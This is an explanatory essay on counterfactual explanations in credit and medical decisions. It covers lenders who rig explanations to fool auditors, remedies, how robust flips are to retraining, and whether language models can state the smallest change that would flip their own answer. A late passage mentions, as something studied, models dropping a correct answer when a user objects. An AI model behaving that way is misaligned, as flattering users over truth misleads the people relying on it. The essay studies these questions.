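A true flip doesn't show that the data were right either. A flip that removes the missed payment is just as valid if a clerk recorded the missed payment by mistake, and the woman needs her bank statements to prove the mistake. The data can also be incomplete. Bordt and colleagues imagine a medical model that has a patient's age and blood pressure but no record that he smokes. An explanation could attribute his disease to age when smoking caused it, and no change to the recorded data would correct that.

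A flip also doesn't show who is responsible. In the invented version of the Vienna case, CK would have got her phone contract at 35, whether the fault lies with the firm that set the age bands or with the phone company that chose the cut-off and relied on the score. In the worst case, according to Bordt and colleagues, an explanation makes people believe a decision was objective when it wasn't.

### Remedies and what they fix

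If a lender declares its method in advance, it can't choose how to measure distance after seeing which changes flip the decision. Hinns and colleagues want the declaration to cover the model, the search, the ranking, the rule for ties and the random seeds. It should also limit the search by steps rather than seconds, because a faster computer gets further in the same time. They would prefer a whole sector, such as banking, to adopt one standard, so that each lender has less to choose. But an auditor who reproduces an explanation learns only that the declared method produces it, not whether the lender tried twenty methods before declaring one.

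Declaring the search method also lets a dishonest lender train its model to look fair under that method, if the auditor uses the same one. To get around this, the auditor can check the declared method and then run another that she has not announced, preferably an exact one.

Logs would make the trick harder to use. The lender has to alter men's files before running the search, so a record of the file it decided on and the file it explained would show the extra half-year. The lender keeps the log and could falsify it, but that would be more clearly wrong than choosing an odd distance measure. Recording the model version also shows which model an explanation described. This matters because, as *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* points out, a refitted model may reject applicants again even after they follow the advice.

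An examiner who can query the model doesn't have to rely on what the lender chooses to show. She can submit a thousand files, change the sex in each, and count how many decisions flip. Bordt and colleagues argue that she needs such access even to check whether the explanations have anything to do with the model, and that once she has it she should ignore them and test the decisions. Ignoring the explanations goes too far, because an examiner who looked only at decisions could miss unfairness in what the lender tells people after refusing them. Applicants also need advice, whether or not an examiner finds it useful. The lender's worry about secrecy is easier to address, since an authority or a court can run the queries in confidence.

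Audits of whole groups can find bias that works through proxies, which the change that flips one person's outcome may not reveal. The auditor whom Slack and colleagues fooled was already averaging over groups, but she averaged explanations that the lender had trained its model to produce. She could instead compare approval rates for men and women, and then the shares of refused men and women who reapplied and were approved. If men had been getting easier advice and acting on it, their share should be higher. These comparisons would not tell an individual applicant whether her own refusal was sound.

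The most demanding remedy is to use models that people can read. In a 2019 article, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin urged people to do this for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining black-box models. A linear model has one straight boundary, so there can't be a pocket of approvals close to a refused applicant who seems far from success. It also makes some lies detectable. Suppose a lender claims to use a linear score, but tells women that they needed to earn more than €50,000 and men that they needed to earn less than that. In a linear score, extra income helps everyone or hurts everyone, so Hinns and colleagues would conclude that the explanations came from some other model.

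A readable model may be only slightly less accurate. On the German credit data, Bordt and colleagues' logistic regression was right 74% of the time and their more complex model 76%. They expect readable models to resist manipulation better, but in 2022 they knew of no research testing this against a dishonest lender. Slack and colleagues likewise left decision trees and lists of rules for later work.

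A lender with a readable model can still choose among the changes that would flip a decision, and the woman's scorecard had three. The rule can also be unfair, as it would be if a scorecard awarded points for an applicant's star sign. But anyone who sees a readable scorecard can tell which rules to object to, and could ask, in the woman's case, why a missed payment takes off 3 points.

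## Whether the explanation survives retraining

A lender with a readable scorecard can still change it. Suppose the lender tells the woman that two more years in her job would get her the loan. She waits two years and reapplies with exactly 10 points, but the lender has refitted the scorecard to newer loans and refuses her again because the cut-off is now 10.2. If the scorecard counts income euro by euro, another €1,000 a year would have been enough, but the lender hadn't told her to aim for that.

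Ferrario and Loi (2020) named cases like hers "unfortunate counterfactual events" in *A Series of Unfortunate Counterfactual Events*. Lenders can cause them by retraining their models for ordinary reasons. Barocas and colleagues mention recessions and changes in how people borrow, and some of those changes may be responses to the lenders' own explanations.

The smallest change that flips a decision stops at the decision boundary, so any rise in the cut-off reverses the new outcome. If retraining is as likely to move the boundary against the person as in their favour, the new outcome has roughly an even chance of surviving.

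Retraining a model on almost the same data can invalidate its counterfactual explanations. In *Robust Counterfactual Explanations for Tree-Based Ensembles*, Dutta, Long and colleagues (2022) trained a model on German credit data with XGBoost, a tool that adds up the outputs of many decision trees. They then removed one borrower from the data and retrained the model. About 27% of the changes found by two searches for the closest change no longer flipped the model's decision.

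### Equally accurate models that disagree

The lender could also have chosen a different model. Suppose a second scorecard, also with a cut-off of 10, adds 1 point for every €10,000 of income and 2 for each year in the job, and subtracts 2 for a missed payment. Suppose also that both scorecards misclassify one in ten past borrowers, but not the same ones.

| Change to the woman's data | First scorecard | Second scorecard |
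|---|---|---|
| None | 8, refusal | 8, refusal |
| One more year in the job | 9, refusal | 10, loan |
| Two more years in the job | 10, loan | 12, loan |
| €10,000 more income | 10, loan | 9, refusal |
| No missed payment | 11, loan | 10, loan |

The smallest change that flips her outcome is two more years on one scorecard and one more year on the other, and the raise works on only one. The scorecards can also lead to different lending decisions for the same person. Someone with €50,000, no missed payments and a new job scores 10 on the first and 5 on the second.

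Models of similar accuracy can make conflicting predictions about the same person. Researchers call this predictive multiplicity, a term that *Robust Counterfactual Explanations for Neural Networks With Probabilistic Guarantees* (2023) credits to Marx and colleagues. *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (2026) defines the competing models as all those of a given type whose error rate is within a chosen tolerance of a reference model's. If the reference model is wrong 10% of the time and the tolerance is one percentage point, a model that is wrong 11% of the time still counts. Choosing the tolerance is a judgement that depends on the use.

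A flip is still either valid or invalid for the model the lender runs. But the lender had no reason based on accuracy to choose that model over the other, so the woman can't treat her flip as a fact about what makes someone a good borrower. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) reports that Black, Raghavan and Solon call the wider problem a "crisis of justifiability". It also reports earlier findings that models disagree most near their decision boundaries, and that this disproportionately affects people from minority groups. A minimal flip therefore puts the applicant just past a decision boundary, where equally good models are most likely to disagree about her.

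In *On Counterfactual Explanations under Predictive Multiplicity*, Pawelczyk, Broelemann and Kasneci (2020) compared smallest changes with plausible counterfactuals. They found that the plausible counterfactuals were more likely to remain valid across different models. They also proved that, for any one fixed model, plausible counterfactuals require larger changes from the applicant.

Before it sends a letter, a lender could train a few dozen alternative models and count how many would approve the applicant after the suggested change. A small set may be enough if the models are varied. In the experiments in *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026), such a set gave nearly the same estimates of disagreement as a set of about two million.

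### Three ways to leave room

One group of methods looks for a change that flips the outcome under every model whose parameters stay within a stated distance of the current ones. Suppose the lender expects none of the scorecard's parameters, which are its points and its cut-off, to move by more than 0.1. In the worst case for the woman, €10,000 adds 1.9 points, a missed payment subtracts 3.1, a year in the job adds 0.9 and the cut-off is 10.1. Two more years in the job would then give her 9.0 points, which is too few. Three more years and €1,100 more income would get her the loan under any change within the lender's limit, but this raises the distance from her current application from 0.5 to 0.82.

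ROAR, an early method of this kind, looks for the worst case in a linear model and approximates other models as linear. RNCE and APΔS both work on neural networks. RNCE certifies that a flip survives every parameter change within a small interval, while APΔS tests a large random sample of altered networks and gives a guarantee with a stated level of confidence. *Provably Robust Bayesian Counterfactual Explanations under Model Changes* (2026) likewise derives a guarantee for a given size of change.

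This approach works poorly for decision trees. Dutta and colleagues point out that retraining on nearly the same data can rebuild the trees while hardly changing the decisions. Their method, RobX, instead creates 1,000 slightly altered copies of the proposed case, runs them through the current model, and calculates a stability score by subtracting the standard deviation of the outputs from their average. For example, with only four copies, if all score 0.9, the stability score is 0.9. If three score 1.0 and one scores 0.4, the average is 0.85 but the stability score is only 0.59. When the proposed case falls below the required stability score, RobX moves it step by step towards a real approved case that meets the requirement, and stops as soon as the proposed case meets it too.

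Dutta and colleagues prove that, for flips that copy such a real case, the chance that a new model refuses is at most V² / (V² + (τ − 0.5)²), where τ is the required stability score and V is the most that retrained models' outputs typically vary for that case. If V is 0.1 and τ is 0.8, that limit is 10%. The proof assumes that the new models' average output will be above the stability score, which is a large part of what a lender would want to know. They also prove that for any tree model and data set, another tree model exists that invalidates every counterfactual, so no method can protect against all possible changes.

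A third approach trains many models and looks for a file that most of them approve. In *A Probabilistic Consensus-Driven Approach for Robust Counterfactual Explanations*, Kostrzewa, Zieba and Stefanowski (2026) train 40 models on random resamples of the data and measure consensus on each past case by averaging the models' approval probabilities. They train another model to learn what files look like at each level of consensus. To explain a refusal, the program searches for a nearby file that is typical of cases with a consensus of at least γ (gamma), a threshold the lender sets and can later raise without retraining any of the models.

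Kostrzewa and colleagues describe γ as the minimum fraction of models that must agree, but the program uses the models' average probability instead. If all 40 models gave a file a probability of 0.6, all of them would approve it, but the average would be only 0.6. The method also has no formal guarantee, and it can fail if retraining changes the model in a way that none of the 40 models reflects.

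### Eight methods on the same test

Developers of these methods report high survival rates, but usually for the kind of change they had in mind. Kostrzewa and Zięba (2026), in *Robust to Which Model Change?*, a study from September, gave six robust methods and two ordinary ones the same test. They used four data sets, on breast tumours, diabetes, wine quality and applications for home-equity credit (known as HELOC), and trained five neural networks on each. Every method produced one flip for each selected case with a bad outcome. Kostrzewa and Zięba then kept those flips fixed and ran them through 200 changed versions of each network, none of which the methods had seen. There were 25 versions for each of eight kinds of change:

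| Kind of change | What they did | Predictions that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Resampling | Retrained on a random resample of the training data | 4.9% |
| Architecture | Used a wider, narrower, deeper or shallower network | 4.7% |
| New start | Began training from different random weights | 4.6% |
| Labels | Reversed 1% to 10% of the recorded outcomes | 3.7% |
| Training settings | Changed the training procedure or its speed | 3.1% |
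| More data | Added new cases | 2.2% |
| Less data | Removed 1% to 10% of the cases | 1.9% |
| Parameters | Nudged the weights at random within set limits | 0.95% |

Methods with parameter guarantees are designed for the kind of change in the last row, which alters the fewest predictions. On the tumour data, 94% of APΔS's flips survived small changes to the weights, but only 11% survived a new random start, which its guarantee doesn't cover. Two networks can have very different weights even when they agree on nearly every applicant, so a guarantee that covers new starts needs wide limits. When Kostrzewa and Zięba set the limits wide enough to span separately resampled and restarted networks, APΔS found no flip for any of the few cases they tried.

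They also kept apart four measures that a single score can blur:

- coverage, the share of requests for which the method returns anything
- initial validity, the share of returned flips that work on the original model
- robustness, the share of changed models on which the valid flips still work
- distance, the size of the change a person has to make

On the wine data, ROAR's robustness was 93.1%, but that figure covers only the 72.8% of its flips that worked on the original network. Overall, 67.8% of requests ended in a flip that worked before the change and, on average, after it. Pointing to the nearest real case with the good outcome did better, at 82%.

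Kostrzewa and Zięba conclude that published robustness scores are not comparable. Each team chose its own changed models, often only one per data set, and teams differed on whether failed requests counted. Their own two papers report very different scores for RobX on the HELOC data. In this study, 100.0% of its flips survived. In the paper with Stefanowski, only 43% did when RobX used a looser stability threshold and the model was a logistic regression. Someone who saw only one of these figures would learn little about what to expect from their own lender.

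### The price of a safer flip

These are the results for the HELOC data, averaged over all eight kinds of change:

| Method | Valid flips that survived | Requests that ended in a surviving flip | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 2017 search | 52.1% | 52.0% | 0.44 |
| APΔS | 94.7% | 93.8% | 0.36 |
| ROAR | 92.7% | 86.2% | 0.48 |
| RBR (guards against errors in the data) | 66.8% | 65.2% | 0.49 |
| Nearest case with the good outcome | 83.1% | 83.1% | 0.86 |
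| BetaRCE (agreement among 32 models) | 97.8% | 97.7% | 0.92 |
| RNCE | 99.2% | 99.2% | 0.95 |
| RobX | 100% | 100% | 0.96 |
| RobX, stricter threshold | 100% | 100% | 1.37 |

Counterfactuals from the 2017 proposal's search survived retraining only slightly more than half the time. RobX raised survival to 100%, but the required change was 2.2 times as large. For the woman, that would mean a raise of €22,000 instead of €10,000. The stricter threshold made the change another 43% larger, with no added benefit that this test could detect.

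Surviving retraining doesn't always require such a large change, though. APΔS found smaller changes than the 2017 search, and far more of them survived. The 2017 search evidently missed the smallest changes, so part of its poor record comes from the search itself and not from landing on the boundary. APΔS was much less reliable on the tumour data, where 58.5% of its flips survived overall. That may be because Kostrzewa and Zięba used small updates to estimate how far the weights would move, and the estimate for that data set was less than a sixth of the one for HELOC.

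The consensus method allows a more gradual trade-off between survival and distance. On HELOC with a neural network, 65% of the flips found by a similar search without the consensus step survived retraining on a different part of the data. With the consensus step and γ at 0.7, survival rose to 93%, but the distance increased by 22%. Raising γ to 0.9 increased the distance by almost another 50%, while survival rose only to 98%.

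Dutta and colleagues' figures suggest that RobX requires much larger changes than the closest-change search it builds on, although they describe the increase as slight. When they retrained a tree model on the other half of the HELOC training data, only 19% of the changes found by one such search still flipped the decision. RobX raised that to 100%, but increased the average change from 0.19 to 1.55, about eight times as much. They also tried a simpler remedy, requiring a score of 0.7 from the current model instead of 0.5. With another search, this raised survival from 30% to 92% and the average change only from 0.21 to 0.59, but the resulting applicant profiles looked much less like those of real applicants.

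All of these figures probably understate the effort a loan applicant would need to make. Kostrzewa and Zięba let the methods change every feature and did not consider how long a change takes, but a person who can't alter her age or payment history has fewer ways to build a margin.

### When the world changes too

Most of these experiments retrain the model on data from the same source, which assumes that economic conditions don't change. *Time Can Invalidate Algorithmic Recourse* (2024) shows that both ordinary and robust recommendations can fail when the data follow a trend. If wages rise by 3% a year and the lender keeps approving the same share of applicants, an income of €50,000 will count for less in two years than it does today. The paper's remedy is to estimate the trend from past data and aim for where the decision boundary is likely to be in the future, but this helps only partly.

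Applicants can also shift the decision boundary by following the advice. Suppose a lender's advice leads thousands of people to stay in jobs they would have left, without making them any better at repaying. The lender's new data will then include many long-serving employees who default, and the refitted scorecard will give fewer points for years in the job. *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* therefore advises lenders to recommend only changes that make an applicant more likely to repay, and warns them against relying on standard counterfactuals. The advice is sensible for a lender that knows what causes repayment, but Wachter and colleagues proposed counterfactuals partly because that knowledge is so hard to get.

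### Should a lender honour its own flip?

The lender could solve the woman's problem by giving her the loan anyway. Wachter and colleagues suggested that a company could agree by contract to give a person the better outcome if they met the stated terms within a set period. They also mentioned models "artificially frozen" for individuals, so that the lender would judge her second application with the same model that refused her first one.

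The first argument for honouring the flip is that the applicant made a sacrifice, staying in a job for two years because of a statement the lender chose to make. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) argues that recourse is valuable partly because it lets people reach their goals non-accidentally. If the loan depends on whether the lender happens to retrain before she returns, even getting it would be an accident. The lender also controls when it retrains and knows how often its decision boundary moves, while she knows neither.

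But a lender may have learned something important since it wrote to her. Ferrario and Loi imagine a sudden downturn in which the updated model predicts that many people with old flips will default. One of them had run a profitable pub for ten years until a pandemic closed it. A lender that honoured every flip could go bankrupt, and if all lenders honoured them, there might be no credit for anyone. A loan she can't repay would not help the applicant much either. A lender that had to keep every promise might also stop telling people what would have changed the result.

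Dutta and colleagues add that honouring old flips requires a lot of storage and could be unfair, because the lender would accept one applicant and refuse another with almost the same data. Neither objection seems strong. A lender can keep a copy of a refusal letter, and treating the two applicants differently is fair because the lender made a commitment to only one of them. The fairness objection is stronger if the lender accepts anyone whose file matches an old flip, but the lender can limit the promise to the person who received it.

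Ferrario and Loi suggest that a lender could add the counterfactuals it has issued to its training data, marked as approvals, so that the new model tends to approve applicants who make the suggested changes. They did not test this, and they don't discuss one drawback. The added cases record what the old model predicted, not whether anyone repaid, so the new model may learn the old one's mistakes. Kostrzewa and colleagues note that a lender also can't do this when someone else manages the model, as with a score bought from a credit agency. If several new models are about equally accurate, which is known as predictive multiplicity, the lender can instead pick the one under which the most issued counterfactuals still lead to approval.

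The lender can also state the limits in advance. Ferrario and Loi suggest an expiry date, or a condition that outsiders can check, such as a fall in a published economic index. They would also let a lender say it expects to honour 90% of its flips in normal times, 70% in certain bad conditions and none in a named emergency. A percentage is less useful to the woman than a condition, because it doesn't tell her whether she will be among the 10% whose flips aren't honoured. The lender can't tell her either, because it learns which flips are hard to honour only after it retrains.

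A promise and a safety margin protect the applicant from the same risk, but a promise puts the burden on the lender and a margin puts it on the applicant. If the lender promises to honour the flip, the woman can stop after two more years. If it doesn't, she may need three years and €1,100 more income to be safe. The lender seems better placed to bear the cost of routine retraining, because it can spread a few slightly riskier loans over thousands of customers. In a serious downturn, it can fairly ask to be released from the promise if its letter stated that exception. The promise must also last long enough for the applicant to make the change. Six months is enough for someone who has to close a credit card, but not for someone who has to wait two years.

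## Language models asked for their own smallest change

Every flip discussed so far came from a separate program that searched for it. A language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, produces text in reply to a written prompt, so a lender that uses one to assess applications could ask it what would have changed a refusal. Researchers call the answer a self-generated counterfactual. The Dutch data protection authority would not accept it as an explanation, but anyone with access to the model can test it by submitting the changed application.

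Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) ran this test on seven models in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*. When asked for any change that would flip the answer, the models nearly always gave one that worked, but it was usually much larger than necessary. When asked for the smallest change, they usually gave one that didn't flip the answer.

### Mapping the whole boundary

Proving that a flip is the smallest is normally out of reach for a large network. Mayne and colleagues got around the problem by inventing tasks so small that they could try every possible input:

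| Task | What the model is told | What it must answer | Possible inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | Age and level of education | Does this person earn more than $50,000? | 1,920 |
| House prices | Floor area, bedrooms, bathrooms and floors | Does this house cost more than $1.5 million? | 1,600 |
| Heart disease | Age, sex, blood pressure and cholesterol | Does this patient have heart disease? | 1,936 |

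Mayne and colleagues used a template to turn each row of data into a short written description. They asked each model about every description, and the full set of answers showed where its decision boundary lay. The answers didn't need to match people's real earnings, because a flip is a change in the model's own answer.

They then returned to each description and asked the model to revise the data so that it would have given the other answer. One version of the request did not mention the size of the change, while the other asked for the smallest change, told the model to land just across its own decision boundary, and explained how to measure distance. To check whether a revision flipped the answer, they looked up the model's first-round answer to the revised description. That answer came from a separate conversation, so nothing the model wrote later could influence it.

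Their measure, Gower's distance, divides the change in each feature by that feature's full range and averages the results. Ages run from 17 to 96, a range of 79 years, and the 24 levels of education span 23 steps. Suppose a model predicts that a 30-year-old with an associate's degree earns less than $50,000, and the smallest change that flips its answer is a bachelor's degree, one step up. Age stays the same, so the distance is half of 1/23, or 0.022. If the model instead gives age 45 and a master's degree, the distance is 0.138.

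Both suggestions are valid, but the second has an excess distance of about 0.12, which is how much further it went than the smallest flip. Mayne and colleagues averaged excess distance over the valid flips only. Suggesting an age of 31 with the same degree would not have changed the answer, so it would have lowered the model's validity without affecting its excess distance. They also measured exact matches, the share of all cases in which the model found a smallest flip.

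### Too far or not far enough

These are averages over the seven models, which were Gemma 2 27B, Llama 3.3 70B, two versions of DeepSeek-R1, Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4.1 and o3:

| Task | Request | Valid | Excess distance | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | Any flip | 97.1% | 0.13 | 8.5% |
| Income | Smallest flip | 36.3% | 0.02 | 18.1% |
| House prices | Any flip | 95.6% | 0.36 | 0.04% |
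| House prices | Smallest flip | 19.6% | 0.03 | 12.4% |
| Heart disease | Any flip | 97.9% | 0.36 | 0.09% |
| Heart disease | Smallest flip | 27.1% | 0.02 | 14.4% |

Asking models for the smallest change that would flip the outcome reduced average validity on the income task from 97.14% to 36.30%. The rate of exact matches across the three tasks rose only from 2.89% to 14.9%, and no model exceeded 32% on any task.

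OpenAI's o3 shows the overshoot most clearly. When it could choose any flip, all its answers were valid, but their excess distance averaged 0.16 on income, 0.42 on house prices and 0.50 on heart disease. An excess of 0.50 is half the distance between the two most different patients in the data. When o3 had to raise a house's value above $1.5 million, it returned the largest house available (10,000 square feet, five bedrooms, four bathrooms and four floors) in 46% of cases. Similarly, the woman with the scorecard would learn almost nothing about the lender's cutoff from being told, truthfully, that she would have got the loan if she earned a million euros.

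When o3 was asked for the smallest change that would flip the outcome, its validity fell to between 32% and 50%. The valid changes were very close to the minimum on average, but this average overstates o3's ability because it leaves out the harder cases. A small edit works only when the original case is already near the boundary. Between half and two-thirds of the valid changes matched the minimum exactly, probably for the same reason.

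An edit that fails to change the outcome is worse for the person who relies on it. Mayne and colleagues imagine a doctor who asks a model what would have made it rate a patient as low-risk. The model answers that a blood pressure of 110 instead of 135 would have been enough. If the model would still have rated the patient as high-risk at 110, the doctor now believes something false about the model and may pass that number on to the patient as a target.

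Models also made edits that were too small in a test on medical exam questions. Deb Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, asked six models to make the smallest realistic change to a case that would make a particular other answer correct. In one success, the model doubled a patient's weight from 50 to 100 kg, which doubled the right dose of heparin from 1,500 to 3,000 units. In one failure, the model changed a patient with a bowel disease from a man to a woman, and its answer stayed the same.

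Only 228 of 900 attempts (25.3%) were valid. Of the failures, 57% left the answer on the same side and 26% changed more of the case than the test allowed. One DeepSeek model answered 82% of the original questions correctly but produced valid flips for only 10%. The test was harder than Mayne and colleagues' in one way, because the change had to lead to a particular answer. It was also looser, because nobody knew the true smallest change and language models rather than doctors judged whether each edit was plausible.

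### Why the models miss

Mayne and colleagues tested whether the models failed because they couldn't calculate the distances. They asked each model 1,000 questions about which of four alternatives was closest to a given house. Guessing would be right 25% of the time. The models without a built-in reasoning stage were right 58% to 72% of the time, the two DeepSeek-R1 models about 99%, and o3 every time. Since o3's attempts at the smallest flip still failed more often than they worked on all three tasks, arithmetic can't be the main obstacle for the stronger models.

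Another possibility was that the models never worked out what they themselves would answer. DeepSeek-R1 writes out its reasoning before it replies, so Mayne and colleagues read 30 of these records for the larger version. The reasoning compared distances sensibly, but it contained no explicit prediction of how the same model would answer the revised question. It relied on general knowledge, such as that more bathrooms usually mean a higher price, or referred to the boundary of some other model. (Researchers disagree about how closely such records match what produces the answer.)

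They then added a six-step plan to the prompt that told the model to predict its own answers. The model had to propose a revision, predict how it would answer that revision in a new conversation, and move closer to the original if the predicted answer flipped or further away if it didn't. It had to consider at least five candidates and pick the closest valid one. On the house prices, validity rose only from 21.4% to 23.3%, and excess distance also rose.

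One published record of a model's reasoning suggests why. The model worked out that the smallest step available for a 10,000-square-foot house was to remove 500 square feet. It then predicted that this would bring the price below $1.5 million, giving no reason except that area is an important factor. Mayne and colleagues point out that ordinary training rewards a model for predicting text and solving problems, but never for predicting what it would answer in a separate conversation.

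### Rewording the question

Shifting boundaries could also explain the models' failures, because there would be no fixed line to find. Mayne and colleagues tested this with Llama 3.3 70B on the income task. They had o3 write 50 versions of the question, with different openings, structures and orders of the two choices. They also raised the model's temperature, which controls how random its choice of words is. The answers stayed the same for most people and varied only in a narrow band around the boundary. Of the flips that had originally failed, 91.4% failed under all 50 wordings.

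That rules out a shifting boundary as the main reason for the failures. Rewording the question rarely changed the answer for someone well away from the boundary. But a minimal flip puts a person beside the boundary, where the wording did matter. Llama's smallest flips had worked for about 290 of the 1,920 people and failed for about 1,630. If 8.6% of the failures worked under at least one rewording, the validity of roughly 140 flips depended on the phrasing of the question.

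An applicant would want the reverse figure, the share of working flips that fail under some other wording, but Mayne and colleagues don't report it. They also didn't ask for another flip after each rewording of the income question to see whether the new flip changed the same features, which is the other half of the near-duplicate test.

They did reword the request for a flip 20 times, using Llama on the house prices, and found that average validity and excess distance hardly moved. Averages can stay steady while individual people get different answers, though. The overall pattern also survived three other ways of measuring distance, including the one Wachter and colleagues recommended. Llama's smallest flips were valid only 12% to 15% of the time under any of them. (The published table attributes these results to house prices, but its figures for Gower's distance match those for income.)

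Some rewordings have much larger effects. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, collected surprising answers from language models and looked for the words in the prompt that caused them. Google's Gemma 3 27B misread a line of computer code in 26 of 30 attempts when two quantities in it were named "max" and "min". When the researchers renamed them "a" and "b", which doesn't change what the code does, the model misread the line in 1 of 30 attempts. In another case, a model turned a light comedy into a story of psychological decline because the prompt contained the phrase "I'm hooked on being accepted". When the phrase was "I love being accepted", the story stayed a comedy.

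The two wordings in each pair are very similar, yet the difference between them largely decided the result. Karvonen and colleagues looked for odd behaviour, so their examples show how large the effect can be, not how often it occurs.

Whether a model's proposed change flips its answer can depend on how much of the earlier conversation it sees. In *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?*, Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar (2025) asked seven models to change inputs so that their own answers would flip. They tested each change in a new conversation and again with the original answer and the request for a flip still in view. On an income task, 67% of Llama 3.3 70B's changes worked in a new conversation and 99% worked with the earlier text in view. On school maths problems, the earlier text raised one Mistral model's success rate from 0% to 86%. But on a set of invented decisions about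 loans, medical treatment and similar matters, it lowered Llama's rate from 90% to 77%.

The changed case had the same text in both checks, and the researchers had set the temperature to zero. A lender that tests a flip by asking a follow-up in the same conversation may therefore get a misleading result. In one of the researchers' maths examples, a Llama model had to rewrite a problem so that its answer became 25. The correct answer to the rewritten problem was 22, and the model answered 26 when given the problem afresh.

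### Asking the same question twice

Above a temperature of zero, a language model can give different answers to the same prompt. Even with the original names in the code, Gemma answered correctly in 4 of 30 attempts. Karvonen and colleagues therefore treat a flip as a change in a rate. They count an edit as changing the behaviour if the rate moves by at least 50 percentage points, as not changing it if the rate moves by 15 or less, and as neither if the move is in between. A wide gap makes sense because a rate measured over 30 attempts can be uncertain by about 18 points either way.

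If a model refuses an applicant's file in 18 of 30 runs, the smallest change that reverses a refusal may be no change, because the lender can simply run the same file again. An honest explanation would have to include how often the model refuses the applicant now and how often it would do so after the proposed change. As with searches that start from a random point, a tester has to measure the variation between runs before comparing nearly identical files.

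In their other experiment, Deb Purkayastha and colleagues added a phrase giving a patient's race and sex to the start of each medical case, and 20.3% of 5,400 answers differed from the answer without it. But they ran the models at a temperature of 0.7 and did not subtract the changes that repeating the same prompt would have produced. Some of the added phrases also contradicted the case. One prompt introduced a 45-year-old white male and then described a 25-year-old woman. Part of the 20.3% may be bias, but this experiment can't show how much.

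Chance affects Mayne and colleagues' results too, though less. They ran most models at a temperature of zero, but o3 has a fixed temperature of 1, and they used a single recorded answer for each input. Some of o3's narrow misses might have counted as flips on another run. Chance can hardly explain failures on half to two-thirds of the cases, though, and the other models did about as badly when the experimenters raised their temperature to 1.

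### A study in which larger models do better

*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) reports a more favourable result. The researchers tested ten Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. One task was to decide whether a film review was positive or negative, and the other was to decide whether one sentence followed from another. The model then made a minimal edit to the text to reverse its answer, and classified the edited text afresh.

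Larger models flipped their own answers far more often:

| Task | Family | Smallest model | Largest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | Llama 3 | 4% | 89% |
| Film reviews | Qwen 2.5 | 12% | 87% |
| Sentence pairs | Llama 3 | 20% | 89% |
| Sentence pairs | Qwen 2.5 | 51% | 94% |

Each doubling in size went with a rise of about 12 percentage points. Larger models also put more of their edits in the passages that human readers had marked as evidence for the answer. In Dehghanighobadi and colleagues' main results table, the larger model had higher validity in 12 of 18 comparisons between models of the same family, although they wrote that smaller models tended to do better in their experiments.

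Kalyvas and colleagues also tried guiding the models with rationales. Each model first listed the words that had caused its answer, then changed as few of them as possible. These edits were the smallest in 15 of 20 combinations of task and model, and also matched the human evidence best in 15. The researchers conclude that the edits were less faithful, meaning they flipped the answer less often. A rationale can therefore make an explanation look better to a human reader without making it more faithful to the model.

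The evidence that rationales lower faithfulness depends on what they are compared with. The average flip rate was 63% with rationales, 65% when the model could see its original answer while editing, and 62% with the plain request. Rationales produced a higher flip rate than the plain request in 11 of the 20 combinations. The loss is clearest for the three largest Qwen models, where rationales lowered the flip rate in all six comparisons with the plain request. Dehghanighobadi and colleagues also got mixed results when they asked for rationales first. Validity rose from 0% to 74% for one model on maths problems and fell from 90% to 47% for another on the loan-type decisions.

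The two main studies seem to conflict on whether language models can flip their own answers with small edits. Model size can't explain the difference, because Mayne and colleagues' smallest model has 27 billion parameters, and models of that size did well on the film reviews. Results differed even between closely related models. Llama 3.1 70B flipped its own answer on 82% to 96% of film reviews, while Llama 3.3 70B, when asked for the smallest change, flipped its answer on only 10% to 25% of the tabular cases.

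The tasks differ much more than the models. Anyone can reverse a film review by replacing criticism with praise. In Kalyvas and colleagues' example, "dull, predictable, and failed to engage the audience" becomes "engaging, enjoyable, and pleasantly surprising". This edit requires no knowledge of the particular model's decision boundary, because every competent reader would classify the two versions differently. The smallest change that flips an answer about income has to just cross the model's own boundary, which may fall between the ages of 33 and 34, and general knowledge isn't enough to locate it.

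The two studies also used different measures. Kalyvas and colleagues measured how much of the original text survived an edit, and they say they don't claim to have found the smallest possible edit. Given the plain request, the largest Qwen model changed about 22% of the text in a film review. Perhaps a quarter of those changes would have been enough, but measuring the surviving text can't show this. Mayne and colleagues could detect the overshoot because they had mapped the whole boundary.

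In both studies, large models could usually produce an edit that flipped their answer when they had room to go well past the boundary, as Mayne and colleagues' models did when asked for any flip. Neither study shows a model that can reliably find its own boundary. The studies differ on whether scale helps, because Mayne and colleagues saw no clear link between a model's general ability and its success. But they compared only seven models, nearly all from different families, and much of the improvement that Kalyvas and colleagues found was among models smaller than any of those seven.

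### Newer models

Newer models have replaced all seven that Mayne and colleagues tested. Kalyvas and colleagues also used older models, although their study dates from September 2026. Nobody appears to have published the same test, with a fully mapped boundary, on current models. Better general reasoning might help, but o3 could already calculate every distance correctly. It lacked accurate predictions of its own answers, and the evidence on whether newer models have improved at that is discouraging.

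Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, asked models including Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro to predict how often they would behave in certain ways, such as dropping a correct answer when a user objects. The study then measured the correlation between predicted and actual behaviour, where 1 means a perfect match and 0 means no relationship. The correlation was 0.04 when the models saw only a description of the situation and 0.24 when they saw the exact test questions. It was 0.28 when the models were asked about capable AI agents in general instead, so asking about the model itself added nothing. The newest models were no better than the small ones at predicting their own behaviour.

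None of these questions asked for the smallest change that would flip an outcome, and a model could be poor at estimating rates yet good at identifying the single fact that decided a case. Still, the general pattern matches what Mayne and colleagues found in DeepSeek's reasoning, which drew on common knowledge about houses rather than anything particular to the model.

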